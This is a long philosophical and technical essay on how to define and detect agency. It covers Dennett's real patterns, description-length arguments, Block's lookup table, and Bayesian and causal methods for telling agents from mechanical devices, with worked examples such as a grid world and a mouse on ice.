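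The entropy formula for a biased coin gives a rough estimate of the savings. If one dot in a hundred is wrong, it takes about 73 bits to specify the errors. If a quarter are wrong, it takes about 730, so describing the bars and the errors is still shorter than listing every dot. If half are wrong, describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett doesn't think there is still a pattern in that last picture, even though the same program made it.

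His example of an agent comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell comes on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise goes off. This rule predicts the whole grid perfectly. In principle, an arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so it could play chess. Someone who realises that the cells are playing chess can predict what they will do by looking for White's best move, instead of following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps.

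Dennett describes treating the grid as a chess player as compression on a stupendous scale, but much of what this saves is calculation time, which a count of bits doesn't measure. The Game of Life's rule is very short. Together with the starting grid, it already gives every later state of every cell, so adding that the grid is trying to win at chess can't shorten that description. The chess description is shorter because it starts from the position on the board and predicts only the next move. Anyone applying the predictive definition therefore has to decide in advance what the models should predict and whether to count the calculation needed to use them.

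### In the eye of the beholder

This raises the worry that agency is only a name for our own limitations, since we rely on goals when we can't do the physics. Dennett discusses a version of this objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians could predict everything we do, and even the Dow Jones average days in advance, from the motions of our particles. They might have no more use for our beliefs and desires than engineers have for a thermostat's. It might then seem that we have beliefs and desires only from the point of view of observers as limited as ourselves.

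Dennett answers that even if the Martians predicted every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he ordered 500 shares of General Motors, they would miss a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have affected the market in the same way. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

Such patterns are also useful for changing things. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more people in New York would understand it. Knowing what the sign means to passers-by helps more in predicting the size of the crowd than knowing the colour of its letters.

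I think this reply also works for the predictive definition, at least once someone has fixed the record and the language.

The number of bits a goal saves is then as objective as the amount a file shrinks under a given compression program, and it is the same even for a Martian with no need to save bits. Virgo and colleagues similarly hold that adopting a stance is optional, but that the patterns that make it possible are real properties of the system. They add that the beliefs and norms belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and that another observer might attribute different ones.

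Dennett accepts much of this. He imagines two people who interpret the same woman's behaviour slightly differently. Each makes some wrong predictions and treats them as noise. They may disagree about even her most serious decisions, yet both may predict well over the long run, with no deeper fact to show that one of them has found her real beliefs. If the same can happen with goals, two different goals might each save about 280 bits on the same record. The part would still have a certain degree of agency, even though there might be no fact about which of the two goals it has.

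### Rivers, storms and lightning

Many things that aren't agents have predictable high-level effects. Most people couldn't draw the bends of a river, but they can predict that it will reach the sea. A storm may be certain to flood a coast even if nobody can predict its individual gusts. Both resemble the chess program, whose victory is easier to predict than its moves.

Good models of the river and the storm don't use the effect to predict the behaviour. Given a perfect description of the land, the rule that water runs downhill predicts the river's course without mentioning the sea. A model in which the river is heading for the sea is no shorter and is less accurate. It fails for the Okavango, which ends in the Kalahari, where its water evaporates. It also wrongly predicts that a river will climb one metre to reach a long descent on the other side, as a traveller bound for the sea would.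 Similarly, forecasters use the storm's wind to predict the flood, but they don't need the flood to predict the wind. The definition therefore has to require that the effect helps to predict the behaviour, not just that the effect is predictable.

Lightning is a less clear case. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, so you can protect an underground pump by making another path more obvious. The advice is sound, and Dennett grants that the intentional stance works at least a little in such cases. A definition of agency that allows degrees can accept this too. But how much the stance simplifies prediction depends on the alternative model. It spares the electrician a lot of physics, but it might not help someone who already had a short, accurate physical model.

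A ray of light that travels from a lamp in a swimming pool to someone's eye bends at the surface, and its path is the quickest one available. We can predict the path from this fact or from the law of refraction, and the two are equally accurate and about equally short. It seems wrong to call the ray an agent on these grounds. We could avoid this by requiring the description in terms of a goal to do strictly better than the mechanical one, which is roughly how the Bayesian versions of the idea work.

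### What the rest of the system gives away

Assuming a perfect description of the rest of the system causes a different problem. If the boundary runs around the chess program, the board is part of the rest, and a perfect description of the board throughout the game includes all the program's moves. Every model of the program then predicts those moves perfectly, so the best model is the shortest one, which is empty. Taken literally, the definition would rule out agency in anything whose behaviour leaves a complete trace in its surroundings.

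To avoid this, the description can cover how the rest of the system works and what has happened so far, but leave out what happens next. For example, to predict the program's forty-first move, we may use the rules, the earlier moves and the opponent's way of playing, but not the position the move produces.

Even then, the surroundings can reveal what the part will do. Suppose an identical program is playing an identical game in another building, one minute ahead. "It plays whatever the other one played" is a very short model that predicts every move without mentioning winning. But building a copy of an agent surely doesn't take away the original's agency. It would help to also require that a model use only those facts about the rest that reach the part through its inputs. The other program sends nothing to this one, so the model couldn't refer to it.

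With this restriction, describing the rest of the system becomes an advantage. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes a man who plays two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Someone who watched only one board would take him for a genius. But the moves on the other board also reach him, and a model in which he copies them predicts everything he plays. A model in which he picks one of the three best moves still needs 1.58 bits to specify each move. If his goal in that model is to win both games, the model also predicts the wrong outcome. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so he will either win one game and lose the other or draw both.

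### The choice of language

The bit counts also depend on the language used for the description. Fifty bits for the goal is plausible only if the language already has a short expression for checkmate. Otherwise, we would first have to define the pieces, the board and the rules. The choice of language matters most when the record is short, and some records can't be extended.

Dennett points out that the same data can look quite different in another format. If someone divides one of the noisier pictures of bars into groups of four dots and writes each group as a single symbol, the groups don't line up with the bars, and the result looks random. How the data looks also depends on what the observer knows. Expert chess players can recall a position from a real game very accurately after a glance, but they do much worse if the same pieces are placed at random. Novices find both equally hard.

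We can't make just anything an agent by inventing a suitable language. We could give a stone's entire path a one-letter name and call it the stone's goal, but a language can't give every possible path a short name. Dennett considers a similar trick with his pictures, which is to name them A to F and send only the letter. It fails because a general system has to name all possible pictures of 900 dots, and some of those names must be as long as the full listing.

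This rules out languages invented to fit the data, but it doesn't determine which existing language to use. It also leaves open which effects count as high-level, since one language may have a word for an effect that takes a page to describe in another. Human languages have short words for the things humans tend to want, so an observer who measures agency in one of them may underestimate the agency of a creature with very different aims.

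### A table of answers and a body run from Mars

Under the predictive definition, whether a system is an agent depends only on its behaviour, not on what produces it. Block's best-known thought experiment is an objection to this kind of view, though it concerns intelligence rather than agency. He imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in that time, so a large team could in principle list every one in which the machine's replies are sensible. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

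When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Its answers are always sensible, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the intelligence in its answers belongs to the people who wrote the list.

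If a chess machine of the same kind stored a good move for every position, and played the same moves as the program in the earlier example, it would have the same agency under the predictive definition. The table describes the machine without mentioning goals, but it is far too long to be useful. For the conversation machine, Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and 100 sentences per hour. An hour of conversation then has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The only short models of such machines refer to what their outputs achieve.

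Someone could accept this result, because agency and intelligence may be different properties, and a person playing against the chess table still does best to ask which move would win. Those who think an agent must work out for itself what to do need to add a condition on what happens inside the system.

Block discusses one such condition, that the internal method must not require exponentially more resources as the task gets longer. He replies that anyone who adds this condition has already conceded his main point, that inner processing matters. He also doubts that the condition is enough, because a computer might imitate a person by calculating the motions of all the particles in that person's body. This needn't become exponentially harder as the conversation goes on, but Block thinks this computer wouldn't be intelligent either. *Behaviorism and psychologism* defends the opposite view,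 that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows its lack of intelligence.

Block's argument requires only that his machine be logically possible. In practice, the lookup table would be too large to build, so behaviour is fairly good evidence of what is inside a system. Dennett notes that a ten percent increase in what a system has to handle tends to increase the complexity of its internal design by orders of magnitude. Since the brain is finite and fast, he infers that it must rely on compact principles that it can extend to new cases. The same reasoning applies to any other system that handles a very wide range of situations.

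In a 1983 example from Christopher Peacocke, a computer on Mars controls a brainless human body by radio. The computer stores a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do, given any history and present stimulation, so the body behaves exactly as a human would. Peacocke calls the body a Martian marionette and denies that it has beliefs or desires.

If we draw the boundary around the body alone, the computer's signals come from outside it. "It moves as the signals direct" is then a short and perfectly accurate model, so the body has little agency of its own. If we draw the boundary around the body and the computer together, no such model is available, and the good models again describe what the combination achieves. The predictive definition therefore agrees with Peacocke about the body alone, but counts the larger system as an agent even though the computer works from a list, as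 Block's machine does.

Block draws a similar distinction when he compares his machine to a two-way radio. A radio gives sensible replies because someone at the other end hears the questions. The people who wrote the machine's table don't hear them, so the machine has a capacity to respond that the radio lacks. The predictive definition also separates the two, when predictions are restricted to using what reaches the part. We can predict the radio's output from the signal it receives, but the table receives only the questions, so to predict its answers we have to consider what would be sensible to say.

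## Weighing an agent description against a mechanical one

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau and colleagues compare models with and without goals by calculating the probability that a system is an agent. They apply Bayes' rule to a record of the system's inputs and outputs. The only alternative they allow is that the system is a device, which is described directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs.

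A system can be an agent in this sense without planning, like the chess table. Another example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well even without searching ahead, and a mechanical description of it would mostly be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

Let *x* be the sequence of inputs and *y* the sequence of outputs. Each device model *d* gives a probability for the outputs. The observer doesn't know which device the system might be, so she averages over all of them, giving each a prior weight *w*(*d*):

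*P*(*y* | *x*, device) = Σ *w*(*d*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *d*)

This kind of average is a mixture. If *d* is a program of *n* bits and has the weight 2⁻ⁿ, its term in the sum corresponds to a code length of *n* bits plus the bits needed to correct its errors, as in the minimum description length principle. The code length for the whole mixture is never greater than that for its best single term.

The mixture of agents has the same form, with utility functions in place of devices:

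*P*(*y* | *x*, agent) = Σ *w*(*u*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *u*)

To get probabilities from a utility function *u*, Orseau and colleagues work out the best actions at each step and assume the agent usually takes one of them. With probability *ε* it instead takes one of the other actions, each equally likely. For example, if one of four actions is best and *ε* is 0.1, the best action has probability 0.9 and each of the others about 0.033.

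The observer doesn't know *ε* either. Averaging over all values from 0 to 1 gives a neat result. If the system took *T* actions and *B* of them were best for *u*, then

*P*(*y* | *x*, *u*) = (1/*n*₁ × 1/*n*₂ × … × 1/*n*_T) × 1 / [(*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *B*)]

Here *n*ₖ is the number of best actions at step *k* if the system took one of them, and the number of other actions if it didn't. These factors are a penalty for choices that the goal leaves open. C(*T*, *B*) is the number of ways to pick *B* steps out of *T*, and the last fraction is a penalty for not knowing in advance how many errors there would be or when they would occur.

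Suppose a system takes ten steps, each time choosing among four actions, one of which is best. If all ten choices are best, the formula gives 1/11. If two are errors, it gives 1/4,455. Random choice would produce the same ten steps with a probability of about one in a million, so even with two errors, the system's behavior is far easier to predict by assuming it has the goal than by assuming it acts at random.

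Finally, the observer gives "agent" and "device" a prior probability of 1/2 each. These cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

*P*(agent | *x*, *y*) = *P*(*y* | *x*, agent) / [*P*(*y* | *x*, agent) + *P*(*y* | *x*, device)]

The system is probably an agent if the agent descriptions, taken together, predicted its behaviour better than the device descriptions did. Orseau and colleagues call this probability subjective because it depends on the observer's prior assumptions.

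### Six paths through a grid

The method is tested on a grid with walls and four balloons: red, green, blue and magenta. A triangle moves up, down, left or right, one cell at a time. Each balloon corresponds to one possible goal, and the best moves from every cell are computed for each goal.

The devices are much more limited. A device responds only to its last move and the cell ahead, which can be empty or contain a wall or one of the balloons. That makes 24 possible situations. A device is a table with a move for each situation, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible tables. Devices can also make errors. The mixture in effect learns the table as it goes. The first time a situation comes up, each move has probability 1/4. If the system makes the same move every time, that move's probability rises to 2/5 on the second occasion and 1/2 on the third.

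The table below gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability. A lower value means a better prediction, and one unit is about 1.44 bits. I calculated the odds in the last column from these values, assuming equal priors.

| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
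| Clumsy route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Switching goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

The clumsy route took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, yet the agent description is still better than the mechanical one, because the balloon is hard to reach and a device that sees one cell ahead has little information to guide it. Listing 66 moves with four options each would take 91.5, so describing the route by its goal saves about 28 bits despite the mistakes.

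The same comparison shows a weakness in the result for random moves. A plain list of 100 random moves has a length of 138.6, which is shorter than either description. Neither description is useful, but the method has to divide all the probability between them, and it gives "device" 92 per cent. It would probably also classify the person who presses the dam's buttons at random as a device, although a table of responses describes that person no better than a goal does. Reporting how much shorter or longer each description is than a plain list, along with the odds, would be more informative.

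Conclusions from short records also depend heavily on the prior. If the observer initially thinks only one system in a thousand is an agent, the odds that the system that went straight to the magenta balloon is an agent fall from 940 to 1 to about even. The conclusions about the other five paths would stay the same.

### How much the families of models decide

In the path with two goals, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns towards the green one before it arrives. With a fixed goal, the agent description scores 92.14, much worse than the device description's 64.49 (lower is better). Orseau and colleagues therefore let agents switch goals at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1). This only slightly worsens the score for an agent that never switches, and it lowers the agent description's score for this path to 30.30.

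This addition is sensible because people do change their minds. But the devices could not switch from one table to another, and letting them do so might have narrowed the gap. The devices also have no map, while the calculation of the best moves uses the whole layout of the grid. The odds of 700 trillion to 1 compare only these families of models, and a better family of devices could change the odds a lot.

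The choice of goals matters just as much. Orseau and colleagues remark that one may be tempted to say that the wall-follower "wants to avoid walls", but that this stops seeming like agency once we know the simple rule for turning. They didn't test this, because avoiding walls isn't one of their four goals. That goal would probably have done worse than the mechanical description anyway, because next to a wall it rules out only one of the four moves, which saves about 0.4 bits at each step. A more specific goal, such as staying next to a wall while moving forward, might have done better.

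The error rate *ε* is another assumption. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) discusses agents that try to keep a wide range of actions and situations open to them. These agents can perform as well as reward maximisers, but their behaviour is much more varied, and the paper suggests they could be said to have more agency. In the grid, an observer who looked only for balloon-seekers would treat all this variety as error.

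Orseau and colleagues also chose the paths the triangle follows, mostly to illustrate clear cases. These examples show that the formulas can give sensible answers when someone has picked suitable goals and devices. We don't know whether the method would agree with people about less obvious cases. Orseau and colleagues suggest comparing it with human judgements but did not do so.

### The interpreter among the devices

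Tables with 24 entries are very restricted devices. For a general theory, Orseau and colleagues consider every device that a computer could simulate, and give a program of *n* bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ. This is Solomonoff's prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 as a general way to favour simple explanations. A predictor that uses this prior learns to predict any computable behaviour, but the prior creates a problem for the definition.

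Some of the programs can plan. In particular, there is a program that takes any utility function, works out the best actions and carries them out. Call it an interpreter, and let its length be *c* bits. If an agent's utility function takes *n* bits, then the interpreter followed by that utility function is a device of *n* + *c* bits that behaves in exactly the same way. Every agent therefore has a copy among the devices, with a weight smaller by a factor of 2ᶜ. It follows that

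*P*(*y* | *x*, device) ≥ 2⁻ᶜ × *P*(*y* | *x*, agent)

and so the probability that the system is an agent can never exceed 1/(1 + 2⁻ᶜ).

If *c* is 10, the limit is about 0.999, and if *c* is 1,000, it is extremely close to 1. Even then, the evidence for agency can't exceed *c* bits, however long we watch. A chess program might reach the limit after a few dozen games, and the next million would add no evidence. *c* is the length of a planner in our chosen programming language, so it doesn't depend on the chess program. If the language has a built-in command for planning, *c* is tiny, and then nothing can be much more likely to be an agent than a device.

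Orseau and colleagues suggest replacing Solomonoff's prior with a speed prior, which also penalises devices for computing time. The penalty could, for example, grow by one bit each time the running time doubles. Planning usually takes a great deal of computing, so a device that uses an interpreter to imitate an agent gets a larger penalty, and the description of a real agent as an agent can beat that imitation by a wider margin.

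But this creates the opposite problem. If every device can also be described as an agent, then everything may look like an agent, because the calculation of the best actions doesn't count against the agent models. Suppose a device does a long calculation and prints the answer. The calculation counts against a mechanical description of the device, but if we describe it as an agent whose goal is to print that answer, only the statement of the goal counts.

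To compensate, Orseau and colleagues propose reducing the weight of a goal of *n* bits from 2⁻ⁿ to, for example, 2⁻²ⁿ. A 50-bit goal would then have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of 2⁻⁵⁰. They offer this as one possible correction and don't derive the factor of 2. The correction penalizes complicated goals most. A system with a 5,000-bit goal would need another 5,000 bits of evidence to count as an agent, even if it pursued the goal perfectly.

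Penalizing both descriptions for computing time would shrink the difference between them to roughly *c* bits again, because the interpreter and the agent it copies do the same planning. The definition therefore has to penalize planning less in an agent description than in a device description. That makes some sense if the observer is a person who can guess what a rational player would do more easily than she can trace a mechanism. Orseau and colleagues do mention priors that depend on the observer's knowledge and computing power. But with such priors, two observers with the same record and the same language can still disagree, because they find different calculations hard.

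### Goals that contain the whole behaviour

The interpreter turns agents into devices, and the reverse conversion is just as easy. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) consider an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer tries to describe the system as acting optimally to reach some goal, given some beliefs about its surroundings. In their framework, the goal is always that a "success" happens at least once, and the system needn't find out whether the success has happened.

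They prove that a policy is the only best one for some combination of goal and surroundings if and only if it is deterministic, meaning it involves no chance. A random policy can't be the only best one because it is a mixture of other policies, and its probability of success is an average of theirs. At least one of those policies must do at least as well as the average.

For the other direction, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, construct surroundings to fit the behaviour. As long as the system behaves as it actually does, it keeps some chance of success. If it ever does anything else, it enters a state they call "doom", where success never happens. The wall-follower is then a perfectly rational agent that believes it must turn at every wall or lose any chance of success.

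They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge for the Bayesian test, because the goal here predicts every action rather than just fitting the behaviour.

The challenge is less serious for Orseau and colleagues than it may sound. Like the beliefs of Dennett's lectern, the doom description will normally be longer than the mechanical one, because it has to add that any departure from the behaviour is fatal. The wall-follower would still be classified as a device. But if only length counts, the interpreter and the doom construction together prevent either kind of description from beating the other by much more than a fixed amount on deterministic behaviour. Allowing for errors adds a further penalty, which grows very slowly with the record. Whether something is an agent then depends largely on the two constants.

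McGregor and colleagues don't believe the doom description usefully explains any real agent. They acknowledge that their framework can't determine which attributions are better, and suspect the answer involves limited resources. Limits do affect the theorem. Suppose a driver has to take the second exit on a road but can't tell the exits apart or remember passing one. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses both. Without memory, his only optimal policy is to exit at random, with probability 1/2 each time, which succeeds a quarter of the time.

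Beliefs inferred from behaviour can also be strange. In another of their examples, a system's first attempt usually succeeds, say nine times in ten, but the system can't tell whether it did. If the attempt succeeded, action A would bring a second success. If it failed, only action B can bring a first one. A system that wants to succeed at least once should always choose B, because A helps only if it has already succeeded. An observer would infer that the system believes the first attempt failed, although it probably succeeded.

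The same past behaviour can fit different sets of beliefs and goals, which lead to different predictions about what the system will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well an observer can use an agent's past behaviour to predict what it will do in new surroundings, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent's behaviour.

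### Checking the inside for consistency

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, examine a system's internal states instead of comparing predictions. They ask whether we can consistently interpret those states as beliefs. They assume that we already know the states and how they change, which they admit is a strong assumption.

A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which someone acts on a world whose state she can't see directly. Her actions affect the hidden state, she receives signals that depend on it, and she wants as much reward as possible over time. To read a machine as solving such a problem, we need a map *ψ* that assigns to each internal state *m* a belief *ψ*(*m*), which is a probability for each hidden state. The reading is consistent if it meets two conditions:

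- When an input moves the machine from *m* to *m*′, the belief *ψ*(*m*′) is the one that Bayes' rule gives for someone who held *ψ*(*m*), acted as the machine did and received that input.
- The machine's output in state *m* is the best action for someone who holds *ψ*(*m*).

Biehl and Virgo construct an example from a known solution to a small problem with two hidden states. The machine's state is a number *m* between 0 and 1, which we read as the probability of hidden state 1. Its output is 1 if *m* is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. After output 2, an input of 1 changes *m* to

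9/5 − 72/(5*m* + 60)

This looks nothing like reasoning. Take *m* = 0.5, for which the formula gives 0.648. In the decision problem, someone who thinks the two hidden states equally likely and takes action 2 should expect hidden state 1 next with probability 0.45. Signal 1 has probability 0.9 in that state and 0.4 in the other. After receiving it, she should believe in hidden state 1 with probability

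(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

The formula agrees with Bayes' rule for every other value of *m* too.

The beliefs don't have to be true, because a machine can reason consistently about a world nothing like its own. The rewards don't have to exist outside the interpretation either. Biehl and Virgo therefore define an agent as a machine paired with a decision problem that someone can interpret it as solving.

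This freedom makes the test very easy to pass. For any deterministic machine, we can imagine a hidden world that goes through the same states as the machine in response to the same inputs, and that rewards the action the machine takes in each state. We can then interpret the machine as always knowing the hidden state and acting optimally. The wall-follower passes for much the same reason as in the doom construction. Virgo and colleagues use trivial beliefs like these to explain how some robots manage without any apparent model of their surroundings.

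The test can also reject interpretations we want. It requires exact updating, so under it we can't say that a person believes it will probably rain if she only roughly follows Bayes' rule when she revises that belief. Biehl and Virgo present their definition as one precise example among several possible ones, and say that approximate reasoning is outside its scope. Looking inside a system tells us more than its behaviour does, but we still need a way to prefer an informative reading to a trivial one, and comparing description lengths is the obvious candidate.

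### Goals without a mechanical rival

Three years before *Agents and Devices*, Oesterheld's *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) used Bayes' rule to find the goals of physical things. Preference utilitarians want to satisfy the preferences of everyone who has any, and Oesterheld wanted to define this ethical aim for a world that consists only of cells, such as the Game of Life, where nothing marks which cells belong to someone.

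A structure, in his terms, is any pattern on a finite set of cells at a given time. The probability that it has the utility function *u* is

*P*(*u* | structure) = *P*(structure | *u*) × *P*(*u*) / *P*(structure)

*P*(*u*) is larger for simpler utility functions. *P*(structure | *u*) is the probability that an approximately rational being who wanted to maximise *u* would put this structure there. If many other structures would serve *u* just as well, each gets only a small share of the probability. Entropy, or disorder, goes up with almost any structure in place, so the formula doesn't imply that everything wants to increase entropy.

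This scheme replaces devices with constant utility functions, which amount to not caring what happens. Suppose 1,000 structures are possible, not caring has a prior of 0.9, and some particular goal has a prior of 0.01. If only one structure serves the goal, a being with that goal is certain to choose it, so seeing that structure makes the odds about 11 to 1 in favor of the goal over not caring. If ten structures serve the goal equally well, seeing one of them makes the odds about even. If 500 do, the odds are 45 to 1 in favor of not caring.

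A constant utility function is a weak alternative to an agent description, though, because it predicts that the structure is random, and many things are neither random nor trying to do anything. A crystal, for example, has a very regular pattern for mechanical reasons. Because the scheme includes no mechanical hypothesis, it may attribute the pattern to a goal of producing crystals.

Oesterheld himself lists other problems. Nobody can compute the probabilities, and saying what a rational being would choose requires settling a long-running dispute in decision theory. He also worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate the sum of everyone's welfare.

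Tools would be a problem too. Oesterheld treats "*u* is the goal of this structure" as equivalent to "*u* was the goal of a being that chose this structure". Someone who wants sliced bread might well choose to put a bread knife in the kitchen, so by this equivalence the knife's goal seems to be sliced bread. If the comparison includes devices, the knife is better described as something that goes wherever the hand moves it.

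## Agency as adapting to what one's actions cause

Orseau and colleagues judge a system by a record of what it did, while Kenton and colleagues also ask what it would have done in other circumstances. On their definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

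One objection to a definition based on compression is that it may count a rock as an agent because the rock stops water so well. This is probably exaggerated, since "it stays where it is" is at least as short as any description of the rock in terms of a goal. A stronger objection is that compression can't reveal agency in a system that only ever makes one choice between two options, however carefully it chose. A single bit describes what the system does, and no goal can make that description shorter.

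Unlike the predictive definition, the causal definition can also distinguish the stored table of chess moves from a program that finds the same moves by searching ahead. If the rules change so that whoever delivers checkmate loses, someone can give the program the new rules and it will find different moves, but they would have to write a new table.

### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues explain their method with the example of a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

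A mouse that goes right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The total probability is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

Going left succeeds with probability 0.3, so the mouse should go right. The best choice switches to left only if exactly one of *p* and *q* drops below one half.

| *p* (keeps its footing) | *q* (cheese on the right) | Success going right | Success going left |
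|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The three ordinary variables here are the mouse's choice, its new position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which describes how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism is *p* for the position, *q* for getting the cheese and the mouse's policy for the choice. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account for general readers, calls these mechanisms iciness, cheese distribution and policy.

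An experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. Putting the mouse on the left square changes its position once, and the mouse can't prepare for that. Spreading sand on the ice before every round changes *p*, and a mouse that plays many rounds can learn about the change and adjust its policy. Once the mouse has stopped learning, the experimenter reads off the new policy from its choices, though strictly speaking this takes infinitely many rounds.

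If changing *p* while holding everything else fixed changes the policy, the experimenter draws an arrow from *p* to the policy. The same test applies to *q*. These arrows run against the order of events: the mouse chooses before it reaches the cheese, but the cheese's usual location affects how it chooses.

Researchers who infer causes from data often assume that mechanisms don't depend on one another in this way. For example, altitude affects temperature by the same physical law in every country, however mountainous. An agent's policy violates this assumption, and the method looks for such violations.

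### Telling decisions and goals from everything else

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice (*p*) and the cheese's location (*q*), but the mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues test for this by cutting off a variable's later effects. If the mouse is equally likely to get the cheese wherever it ends up, it has no reason to care about the ice, so its policy stops responding to *p*. Getting the cheese has no later effects in this model, so there is nothing to cut off and the policy still responds to *q*.

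Another test makes the mouse land on a random square whatever it chooses. The mouse then stops responding to *q* as well, which shows that it was responding because of what its choice would cause.

Some things respond to their circumstances, but not because of what their response causes. Suppose a plug of dry wood is blocking the pipe and swells as more water reaches it. Unlike the rock, it changes size when its circumstances change. But it would swell just as much if the water could get past it through a second pipe, so it fails this test.

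Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanisms terminal if it passes both tests. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility, something an agent wants for its own sake, if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, either directly or through other decisions and utilities.

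The discovery algorithm starts with a list of variables, already divided into ordinary ones and mechanisms, and data on how each variable behaves under every combination of interventions. To test whether one variable directly affects another, it holds all the others fixed, varies the first and checks whether the second changes. The mouse example has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs to check. To rule out a direct effect, the algorithm has to repeat the check for every setting of the other four variables.

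They prove that the algorithm identifies all the decisions, utilities and agents correctly under five assumptions:

- The links between an agent's decisions and what it wants form a single group, separate from every other agent's.
- After any intervention on the mechanisms, every agent does what is best for its goal.
- An agent with several equally good policies always picks among them in the same fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
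- Only the mechanisms of decisions have terminal arrows leading into them.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The theorem therefore applies to systems whose agents, if any, are perfectly rational. The proof that the algorithm never marks a non-decision as a decision relies largely on assuming the fourth condition. Under weaker conditions the algorithm still finds the decisions, but it may mark other things too. In the abstract of the 2023 journal version, reprinted as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (2024), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues claim to discover agents only "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

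The first assumption fails in some fairly ordinary situations. If a person and a robot work together towards the same goal, the algorithm reports a single agent. It can also miss an agent. Suppose Anna sometimes charges a toll on the road past her house, and her only goal is less noise from Ben's car. Ben picks his route before he learns whether there is a toll that day, but he knows from experience how often there is one. Anna can reduce the noise only by changing Ben's habits. The algorithm holds those habits fixed when it tests her, so it finds that she doesn't respond to anything about the noise and classifies her choice as chance.

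### Two agents in one learning program

Many programs that learn from rewards have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action would bring. Kenton and colleagues analyse a version with a single choice. The action affects the state of the world, and the state determines the reward. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is

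−(reward − prediction)²

so it is highest when the prediction is exactly right.

For example, suppose two actions have rewards of 3 and 5, and the critic predicts both correctly. The actor takes the second. Then someone raises the first action's reward to 8. If we hold the critic's predictions fixed, the actor still takes the second action, because 5 is still the higher prediction. If the critic can learn, and the actor tries both actions often enough, its prediction for the first action rises to 8 and the actor switches. So the actor responds to changes in the world only through the critic. The algorithm finds two agents here with different goals, and neither goal is to maximize reward.

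In practice, the program steers towards states with high rewards. The usual method of inferring goals from such diagrams misses this if the critic is treated as the only agent and the actor as a mechanical part that acts on the critic's predictions. On that method, an agent has a reason to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a path from the agent's decision to its utility. The path from the critic's predictions to its utility doesn't go through the state or the reward, so one would conclude that the program isn't trying to influence either of them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this case in 2019 as a reason to doubt the method.

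This conclusion doesn't follow once we recognise both agents, because the usual method works only for diagrams with one agent. Kenton and colleagues say that reaching the right conclusion would still require defining the influence that the two agents exert jointly. They also draw a coarser diagram with only the action, the state and the reward, in which the whole program is one agent whose goal is reward. This diagram gives the expected answer, but they don't justify drawing it.

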